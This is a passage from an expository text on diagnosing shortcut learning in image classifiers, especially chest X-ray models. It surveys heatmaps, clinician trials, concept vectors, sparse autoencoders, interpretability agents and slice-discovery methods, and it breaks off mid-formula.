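The researchers checked whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. On 520 findings at Stanford, it did so 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists who marked the same findings hit the outlined area 88.8% of the time. The results varied greatly by finding. For DenseNet-121, the brightest point fell inside the outline for 96.4% of the enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5.3% of the cases in Hanoi of pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs.

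A misplaced heatmap would still be useful if it accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured how plausible each heatmap was by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. The AUROC then measured how well enrichment ranked correct flags above wrong ones. The baseline was the distance between the model's output and its threshold, a simple measure of confidence.

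| Model and site | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 |

In five of the six cases, a plausible heatmap was almost no help in judging whether the flag was right. The researchers suggest that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real case.

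They next combined enrichment with two measures of confidence, using half of the NIH test patients to set the weights. Adding enrichment changed the AUROC for detecting wrong flags by between −0.023 and +0.005. The margins of error rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

For DenseNet-121, adding heatmap concentration to confidence made error detection worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong than others with similar confidence, so the combined score counted concentration against a flag. In Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps went with correct flags, so the rule learned at the NIH penalized the wrong ones. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal for this network, so Grad-CAM was not the cause. Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of diseases, since the hospitals differed in which findings the model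 flagged and how often it was wrong about each. Within single findings, concentration was close to useless for detecting errors at both sites.

Enrichment did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags, even when the researchers recalculated the weights with labels from Hanoi. After such recalculation, it did help detect missed findings, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 at Stanford. But a hospital would need its own labelled cases to recalculate the weights, and the researchers think it would do better to use those cases to adjust thresholds.

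In their data, the models still ranked patients well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds chosen at the NIH failed. On the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford share, DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On the ten it could be tested on in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner. But DenseNet-121's sensitivity to edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it detected about one of 121 cases. The transformer detected none. The two models' AUROCs for edema at Stanford were still 0.83 and 0.76, so patients with edema mostly scored higher than patients without it, but almost all patients with edema scored below the threshold. This can't be due only to a change in how common edema was, because label shift leaves sensitivity unchanged.

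Some of the errors the study counted in the NIH data may be mistakes in the labels, because software extracted those labels from radiologists' reports. Enrichment is also only one way to summarise a heatmap, and disagreement between heatmap methods might be more informative. The researchers did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps, and a person might notice things that a measure of concentration does not capture.

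### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised trial, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanation was a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

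Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault. Clinicians averaged about 73% accuracy without any model, and the table shows how that changed. The figures come from Malcom and Smith's university news report, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and from McKnight's Senior Living.

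| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the bones has to infer that the model is responding to thin bones, that thin bones suggest old age, and that the model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. The participants judged written cases in a survey, so the trial cannot show how they would act with a patient in front of them.

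Heatmaps have added little in some other tests. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a study of software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Users' confidence fell more after a wrong suggestion if they also saw an explanation (by 0.154, compared with 0.056 without one), but the margins of error were large, so this is only a hint that explanations can help people doubt a wrong answer.

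### The case for heatmaps

Heatmaps have helped people find shortcuts, including some that nobody had planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other search results but got only 82% right on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they replaced some of the pictures with ones of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%.

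Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could help people recognize the flaw in their deliberately bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students answered some questions, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

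| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The conditions were much easier here than in the study with 200 participants, which seemed to show the opposite. Every student had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The snow filled the background, and both mistakes the students saw involved it, so almost half of them had thought of it without help. Patients over 80 and blurred backgrounds do not stand out in this way. There was also no comparison group that only looked at the pictures twice.

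*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* argues that explanations can reveal misleading correlations before they harm patients. It cites DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19 X-rays, as well as a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. Inspecting that model showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. The fault was easy to recognise because the predictor was recorded in words, which a heatmap does not provide.

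An explanation can also show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. DeGrave and colleagues did this with a network that redrew negative X-rays as positive ones. The review of medical imaging studies describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to see either redrawn images like these or heatmaps from LIME or another method. People who saw the redrawn images reported significantly better understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only when the model is reliable.

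In the successful cases, the person looking was usually an engineer or researcher with time to examine many images, and the shortcut was visible and confined to one part of the picture. For such cases, Adebayo and colleagues advised in 2022 that practitioners who suspect a shortcut should make heatmaps of pictures that contain it, for the class they think it predicts. Heatmaps can also highlight a tag that the model ignores, so the suspicion still needs a test, such as DeGrave and colleagues' experiment with X-ray markers. They got the idea of moving the markers from a heatmap, though the experiment would have been just as convincing without one.

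## Can engineers find the cause by looking inside the network?

Engineers who have a copy of a network can go beyond heatmaps and read the numbers it computes at each layer. Each layer's numbers form an embedding of the picture. Several methods try to translate those numbers into things a person can name, such as stripes, a chest drain or a snowy background.

### Testing a concept that the engineer names

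*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. The engineer collects pictures that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures were enough in some cases. The engineer then trains a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of the two groups at a chosen layer. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept's side.

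TCAV calculates how the score for a class *k* would change if a picture's embedding moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the embedding of picture *x*, and ∇hₖ lists how fast the class score rises with each number in it.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Striped pictures cluster around (4, 5) and random ones around (1, 1), with the same spread in every direction. The direction from the random cluster to the striped one is (3, 4), which scales to v = (0.6, 0.8) with length 1. For one zebra photograph, the "zebra" score rises by 2 per unit of the first number and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The score's sensitivity to stripes is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripiness would raise it. For another photograph, the two rates might be 0.5 and −1, which gives a sensitivity of −0.5, so more stripiness would lower the score.

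The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have one, the score for stripes is 0.8. Because only the sign counts, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture would score 1.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, defines a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They rejected "dotted" this way, although it had scored high for zebras at one layer. A direction also captures whatever the example pictures share. When the researchers defined "CEO" by photographs of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to that direction, the top three showed pinstripes.

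To test TCAV against a known answer, researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each. In one training set the word always matched the picture, and in the others a random word replaced it some of the time. The researchers then measured how much each network relied on the words by testing its accuracy on pictures without them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers who saw heatmaps from two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The workers were about as confident when wrong as when right.

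TCAV also suggested a cause for a real error. A model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded mild cases (1) as moderate (2). The model's score for grade 1 was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The link is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test it by removing the aneurysms from the photographs and having the model grade them again.

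As in Adebayo and colleagues' study, the engineer still has to think of the concept first.

### What single units respond to

Network Dissection replaces the engineer's guess with a long list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and compared each unit of a network with 1,197 such concepts. A unit here is one filter of a convolutional layer. The method marks the places where the unit's response is in its top 0.5% and measures how well they match the outline of each concept across the whole collection:

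overlap = (area that both cover) / (area that either covers)

If the best overlap exceeds 0.04, the unit gets that concept as its label. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it when about 8% of each overlaps the other.

Online workers checked automatic labels for the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Among the units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

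Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They mixed the 256 units of one layer with a random rotation and adjusted the next step to undo it, so the network's answers stayed exactly the same. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Single units therefore match nameable concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do, but a network can be just as accurate when its units don't match them as well.

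The match is often untidy. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose two units have to represent three things:

| Picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 |
| Jet | 0.5 | 0.87 |
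| Keyboard | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Horse and keyboard | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to both horses and jets, although they have nothing in common. Later layers can still tell horses, jets and keyboards apart by using the outputs of units 1 and 2 together. This fails only when a horse appears beside a keyboard, because the two units then produce the same outputs as they do for a jet. Such pictures are so rare that training would barely penalise the mistake.

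To explain an error, an engineer needs to know what a unit does on ordinary pictures, and people are poor at working this out. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed online workers nine pictures that activate a unit most strongly and nine that activate it least, then asked them which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

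When the two new pictures were the most extreme in ImageNet, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. When the pictures came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is only slightly less extreme, accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic pictures as the explanation, a common way to visualise a unit, it fell almost to chance. People who understood a unit well in the easy version did not reliably understand it in the harder one.

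The nine networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million pictures, yet none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest design. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to interpret. The researchers point out that the experiment assumes each unit represents one feature. If networks use superposition instead, individual units may be the wrong thing to study.

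### Splitting an embedding into rare features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small extra network that engineers train on the embeddings of a finished one. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write it as

f = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

where *x* is the embedding of one patch of a picture, *f* is a much longer list of feature values, x̂ is the embedding rebuilt from them, and W₁, W₂, *b* and *c* are adjustable. Training minimises

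‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises every active feature in proportion to λ. In the table above, a feature value of 1 for "jet" rebuilds (0.5, 0.87) with a penalty of λ, while "horse" and "keyboard" together rebuild the same numbers with a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours "jet", which is the right reading for nearly every picture that produces these numbers.

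Stevens and colleagues converted the 768 numbers that a CLIP model computes for each image patch, called an embedding, into 24,576 features. Engineers can use these features to test a suspected cause directly. They convert an embedding to features, rebuild it from them, and record the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Then they change one feature, rebuild the embedding again, add the recorded difference back, and run the rest of the network. Since everything else stays the same, any change in the answer comes from that feature.

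A feature that responds to blue feathers was active on the wing in a photograph of a blue jay. When the researchers suppressed it, the network's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in a network that labels every patch of a scene changed the beach's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other patches almost unaffected. The paper supports the method with examples like these and does not report how often it succeeds. The researchers also still had to search manually for features worth changing.

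In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned up 12,000 features one at a time and recorded how the model's probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Only 1,322 features, or 11%, had a clear and concentrated effect, and about 100 of these pushed all the probability onto one concept. The other features had little effect or spread it over many words. Features could still steer the model to more words than single units could, about 550 compared with about 50 in matched samples.

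They also tested whether suppressing a feature removes the errors it should explain. CLIP can mistake a photographed object for a tiger if the word "tiger" is written on the picture. Suppressing features that respond to writing reduced such errors more than earlier defences had. Suppressing background features helped the model classify birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, and suppressing blond-hair features helped it classify the sex of people in portraits. These results are the best evidence that features can cause errors. But the researchers chose benchmarks whose shortcuts were already known, so they knew which features to look for.

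Naming a feature is harder than changing it. Engineers usually look at the patches where the feature is most active, but attention mixes information from the whole picture into every patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the patches that caused them and often found that these were not the most active patches. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" described it better.

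In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineers can measure how understandable such features are. A language model read captions of picture patches together with a feature's activations and wrote an explanation of the feature. A language model then used that explanation to predict the feature's activations on other pictures. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the researchers checked this score in a study with people. The standard measures, such as the accuracy of the autoencoder's copy and the number of active features, correlated neither with this score nor with each other. An engineer who picks the autoencoder that does best on the standard measures may therefore get features that are hard to understand.

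*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Hyland, 2025) reports features for tubes, pacemakers, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs inside MAIRA-2, a model for chest X-rays. An engineer worried about the chest-drain shortcut would look for a feature for tubes, but finding one does not show that the model uses tubes to diagnose a disease. Showing that would take a removal test like the one on the blue jay.

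### Probing MedCLIP layer by layer

Researchers can also test how deep in the network a shortcut appears. Pedersen and colleagues did this with MedCLIP, the vision-language model whose scores on X-rays with and without chest drains were close. Its picture encoder processes an X-ray in 16 consecutive blocks. The researchers kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained 17 one-layer classifiers, called probes, to make the diagnosis, one from the output of each block and one from the final embedding. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

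Other researchers had earlier planted artificial shortcuts in X-ray data. A red square raised confidence in late layers, while noise across the whole image raised it in early ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected drains to behave like the square and the traces of different scanners to behave like the noise.

| Diagnosis and data | Groups compared | Where confidence rose |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, NIH | With and without a drain | From block 13 |
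| Collapsed lung, PadChest (Spain) | Two makes of scanner | Block 3 |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | Two makes of scanner | Blocks 4 to 6 and block 13, alike in all groups |

The two rows for collapsed lung fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence. In the NIH data, confidence on patients without a collapsed lung was higher if they had a drain. A drain shortcut should push the probe towards "collapsed lung", but this measure does not distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no". In the Spanish data, only 0.4% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so a probe that ignored the picture and always gave that probability would have a confidence of 0.496, close to the maximum of 0.5. The test set also had only four collapsed lungs from one scanner, whose images carried an "R" marker in the corner. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from the curves whether the shortcut was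 spread over the image or confined to one spot. Editing the drains or the markers out of the X-rays would be a stronger test.

### Agents that run the experiments

All these methods leave a lot for a person to inspect. Looking at 24,576 features for one minute each would take about 410 hours. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a project in which people labelled directions inside a ResNet-50 by hand as valid or spurious. For 100 ImageNet classes, they then collected pictures that contain only the spurious feature.

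*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V that investigates what individual units in a network respond to. MAIA writes small programs that find the ImageNet pictures a unit responds to most, generate new pictures or edit existing ones, and measure the unit's response. It then revises its hypothesis and runs another experiment. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, for example, it might replace the tie in a picture with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls.

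The researchers built 85 artificial units whose true behaviour they knew, and asked people which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. People chose MAIA's description over a human expert's 53% of the time, and 73% of the time over that of MILAN, an older program that only captions the pictures that activate a unit most.

MAIA also examined a classifier trained to tell apart four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed appeared with a particular background. When the backgrounds changed, its accuracy was 73.1%. From the classifier's 50 most informative units, MAIA picked 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. A new final layer that used only those 22 reached 83.7%, compared with 77.9% for a layer that used all 50. MAIA chose the units without any pictures with balanced backgrounds, so its judgement of them must have been largely right.

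MAIA still needed supervision. It drew conclusions from small samples and tended to confirm its own hypotheses, and the image editor sometimes failed to remove the object it was told to. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with a newer model, the first attempt produced no description for about 10 units from one network and 20 from another.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called SAIA that checks its own explanations. It generates pictures that should score high if an explanation is true and pictures that should score low. If the scores do not separate, it starts again, and it usually settles on an explanation within two to four rounds. The researchers tested it on 130 detectors with a built-in fault, such as a bird detector that lowers its score unless there is a beach.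 Where the fault was strong, a language model that had been given the right answer preferred SAIA's explanation to those of competing methods, including a MAIA-style agent, about 60% of the time.

Ten further detectors had two faults each. SAIA found both faults in four of the five detectors that needed two conditions at once, but in only one of the five where either condition was enough. The MAIA-style agent never found both. The researchers think SAIA stopped searching once it found one explanation, so an engineer who repairs the reported cause could leave another in place.

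In tests on real models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Such a detector would be least reliable for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe was. Nobody knows everything that real models rely on, so explanations of them are harder to check than explanations of the artificial detectors. The artificial faults were also all easy to describe and draw, unlike the traces by which Zech and colleagues' network recognised a hospital. An agent that works through generated pictures would probably miss those traces. MAIA and SAIA both ran on language models from 2023 and 2024, and agents built on newer ones may do better. MAIA's descriptions improved when the researchers gave it a better image generator.

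### Networks that reason through named concepts

Engineers can avoid much of this translation by building a network that uses named concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts, such as "blue wings" and "hooked beak", and computes the label from that list alone:

label = f(g(x))

where *g* turns the picture into concepts and *f* turns the concepts into a label. If the model mistakes a blue jay for a nutcracker, an engineer can see whether *g* missed the blue wings or *f* gave them too little weight.

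The drawback is that the model cannot use any feature outside the list. Suppose two equally common species differ only in leg colour, which is not on the list, and together make up 10% of the photographs. The model can only guess between them, so its accuracy is 5 points lower than that of a network that uses leg colour. The loss can be small when experts already know which features matter. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named the design in 2020, reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

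The other drawback of the original design is that people must specify the concepts and label them in the data, as Joseph and colleagues note. Later versions get the list of concepts from a language model and inherit its biases. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead uses the features of a sparse autoencoder as concepts and has a MAIA agent name them, which brings back the problem of naming features correctly.

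Models that use hand-written concepts can also learn shortcuts. The part that predicts the concepts is still an ordinary network trained to lower a loss, so it can learn to predict "enlarged heart" from the make of the scanner. The engineer would then see reasoning that looks sensible but starts from a concept the model never detected.

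## Can failures be found before users meet them?

Looking inside a network works best when the engineer already suspects a cause. Another approach starts from the model's mistakes on labelled images and looks for what they have in common. The radiologist did this by hand when noticing that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain. Slice discovery automates part of this search. Other methods edit images or write questions to provoke mistakes that a fixed test set might not reveal.

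### Sorting mistakes into groups

In slice discovery, a program converts labelled images into embeddings, groups them so that the model's errors concentrate in some of the groups, and describes each group in words. Somebody then has to check each description on new images.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such program that writes its own descriptions. The program takes its embeddings from CLIP or a similar model, so it needs only the predictions of the network under test, not its weights.

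To form the groups, Domino treats every image as a member of one slice. Each slice has a typical position in the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program adjusts these to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is slice *j*, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, correct label and predicted label of image *i*. The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

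Suppose a network calls an X-ray of a collapsed lung healthy, and two equally large slices contain only collapsed lungs. The network called 90% of the X-rays in slice A healthy and 10% of those in slice B. By its embedding, the misclassified X-ray fits slice B four times as well as slice A. With γ = 0, the probability that it belongs to slice A is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With γ = 1, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 4), or 69%. A higher γ groups mistakes even when the images look less alike.

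Domino describes a slice by averaging the embeddings of its images, subtracting the average for the slice's most common class, and picking from a list of thousands the phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the description of a slice of collapsed lungs might just be "collapsed lung".

The researchers built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they knew which slice of the data the model did badly on. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly. But when the model did badly because a feature correlated with the label, as a shortcut does, a much simpler method that only sorted photographs by correct and predicted label found the slices better than Domino's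 grouping did.

### Do the groups lead people to the right conclusion?

An engineer who reads a wrong meaning into a group may collect the wrong training data. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. Fifteen students with some machine learning experience looked at groups of 20 pictures, each centred on an object that a network often failed to detect, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Domino chose some groups, a similar program called PlaneSpot chose others, and the rest were random samples of the network's mistakes.

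For each group, the students described the kind of picture on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then gathered new pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of that object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

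| Groups chosen by | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random choice was statistically significant. More than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were still wrong.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the pictures in their group. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. This is probably because the programs tend to pick pictures that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network misses skis in 30% of all ski pictures and also in 30% of the 200 that show a crowd. It would then miss skis in 60 crowd pictures, enough to fill a group of 20. A student would describe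 that group accurately but wrongly conclude that crowds cause the errors.

Three students saw each group. All three agreed on its meaning for only 25% of the groups the two programs had chosen, and they gave three different answers for 30%. The study covered one network and everyday photographs, so it doesn't show how radiologists would do with groups of X-rays. But the risk found here applies to any program that selects for errors. An engineer can guard against it by collecting new pictures that fit a group's description before acting on that description.

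### Making the groups more alike

Slices that are easier to describe would still help. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, measure how alike the images in a slice are by linking each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space:

compactness(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here |S| is the number of images in the slice, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. Their program gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

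Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the model's loss on image *i*. The weights may not add up to more than a chosen share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the slice. Suppose the slice may hold two images and λ is 1. Two unrelated images with losses of 3 each score 6. Two images with losses of 2 and 2.2 that are each other's neighbours score 4.2 + 2 = 6.2, so the program picks them although the model did less badly on them.

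Yu and colleagues tested the program on 886 of the public test cases from the Domino project. The scores are Precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked images in the discovered slice that belong to the true slice.

| Program | Correlated feature | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
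| Yu and colleagues' program | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Correlated features, which include shortcuts, remained the hardest cause for this program and for Domino.

The program uses only the loss, so it also works on object detectors. On a collection of driving scenes, a detector's average precision for pedestrians (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 71.4% overall but 53.8% in the slice the program found. All the pictures the researchers sampled from this slice showed night scenes. Johnson and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because the program selected these night pictures partly for their errors, and the detector may do better on night pictures in general.

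### Having a language model propose the causes

Newer programs write hypotheses and then test them. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) averages the embeddings of the images in a class that the classifier got right and subtracts the average of those it got wrong. The difference points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the others lack. LADDER then searches captions or radiology reports for the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference. A language model reads only these sentences and proposes causes of the errors.

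For collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, another name for drains. LADDER scored each image by its similarity to sentences about tubes. The classifier detected about 98% of the collapsed lungs in high-scoring images and 31% of those in low-scoring ones. LADDER thus found the drain shortcut without anyone labelling drains.

The gap between those two figures is probably too large. Elsewhere in the paper, an ordinary classifier scored 60.3% on collapsed lungs without tubes. LADDER infers whether an image shows a tube from the classifier's own embeddings, using sentences chosen because they match the images the classifier got right. Images the classifier got wrong will therefore tend to score low for tubes whether or not they show one.

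LADDER can also search text that does not describe the picture. In the records attached to breast X-rays, it found a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to object detectors, which can be right about one object in a picture and wrong about another. A language model lists conditions that should make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night", and turns captions of parts of the pictures into further hypotheses. A vision-language model then judges whether each hypothesis applies to each object, and the fit is the softmax probability that it answers "yes" rather than "no".

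GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit rises. For example, if a detector misses 20% of the bicycles with a fit of 0.6 and 40% of those with a fit of 0.9, the slope is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, above the threshold of 0.2. The calculation includes objects the detector got right, which protects against the mistake in the skis example. The program accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars" because the errors on distant cars showed no consistent trend. The program uses the steepest slope it finds over many small ranges, which makes chance patterns more likely to pass, but a stricter test based on rank correlation did about equally well.

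To build a benchmark, three experts studied the errors of several detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects, and wrote 42 descriptions of typical failures. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. On the detection part, GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches for combinations of tags. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses and HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices; 74% of the hypotheses and 36% of the slices were related to a failure on the experts' list. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" cannot specify that a person is hiding the bicycle. The benchmark is cleaner than real data because the researchers replaced every error outside the experts' descriptions with the correct answer.

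Zhang and colleagues also compared programs on three older benchmarks, each with a known shortcut. Background correlates with the kind of bird in Waterbirds, sex with blond hair in CelebA, and surroundings with the object in NICO++. The table gives Precision@10, with NICO++ at its strongest setting.

| Program | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
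| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

A program from 2022 already has a perfect score on Waterbirds, so that benchmark can't show whether a newer program is better. Ghosh and colleagues reported that LADDER beat Domino in all their experiments, but here LADDER did worse than Domino on two of the three benchmarks. An engineer choosing a program should therefore not rely on its developers' comparison alone.

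All these descriptions come from a separate model, which can name only what its training text covers. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced captions with descriptions written by vision-language models, LADDER did about as well on photographs but worse on chest X-rays than it had with real radiology reports. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add in *CB-SLICE* that such a description may have no connection to how the tested network reaches its answers.

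Their program therefore works only on concept bottleneck models, whose answers depend on named concepts. It sets each concept to "present" and then to "absent", measures how much the label's probabilities change, and groups the mistakes by the concepts with the most influence. The concepts that describe each group are thus ones that affected the answers. An engineer still has to find out why the network got those concepts wrong.

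### Groups that nobody can name

Some weaknesses may have no description in words. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by their frequency content. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves. Coarse waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fine waves carry edges, texture and noise. For each level of fineness *r*, the program averages the strength *S* of all the waves at that level, whatever their direction:

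P(r) = (1/|Ω(r)|) Σ S(u, v)

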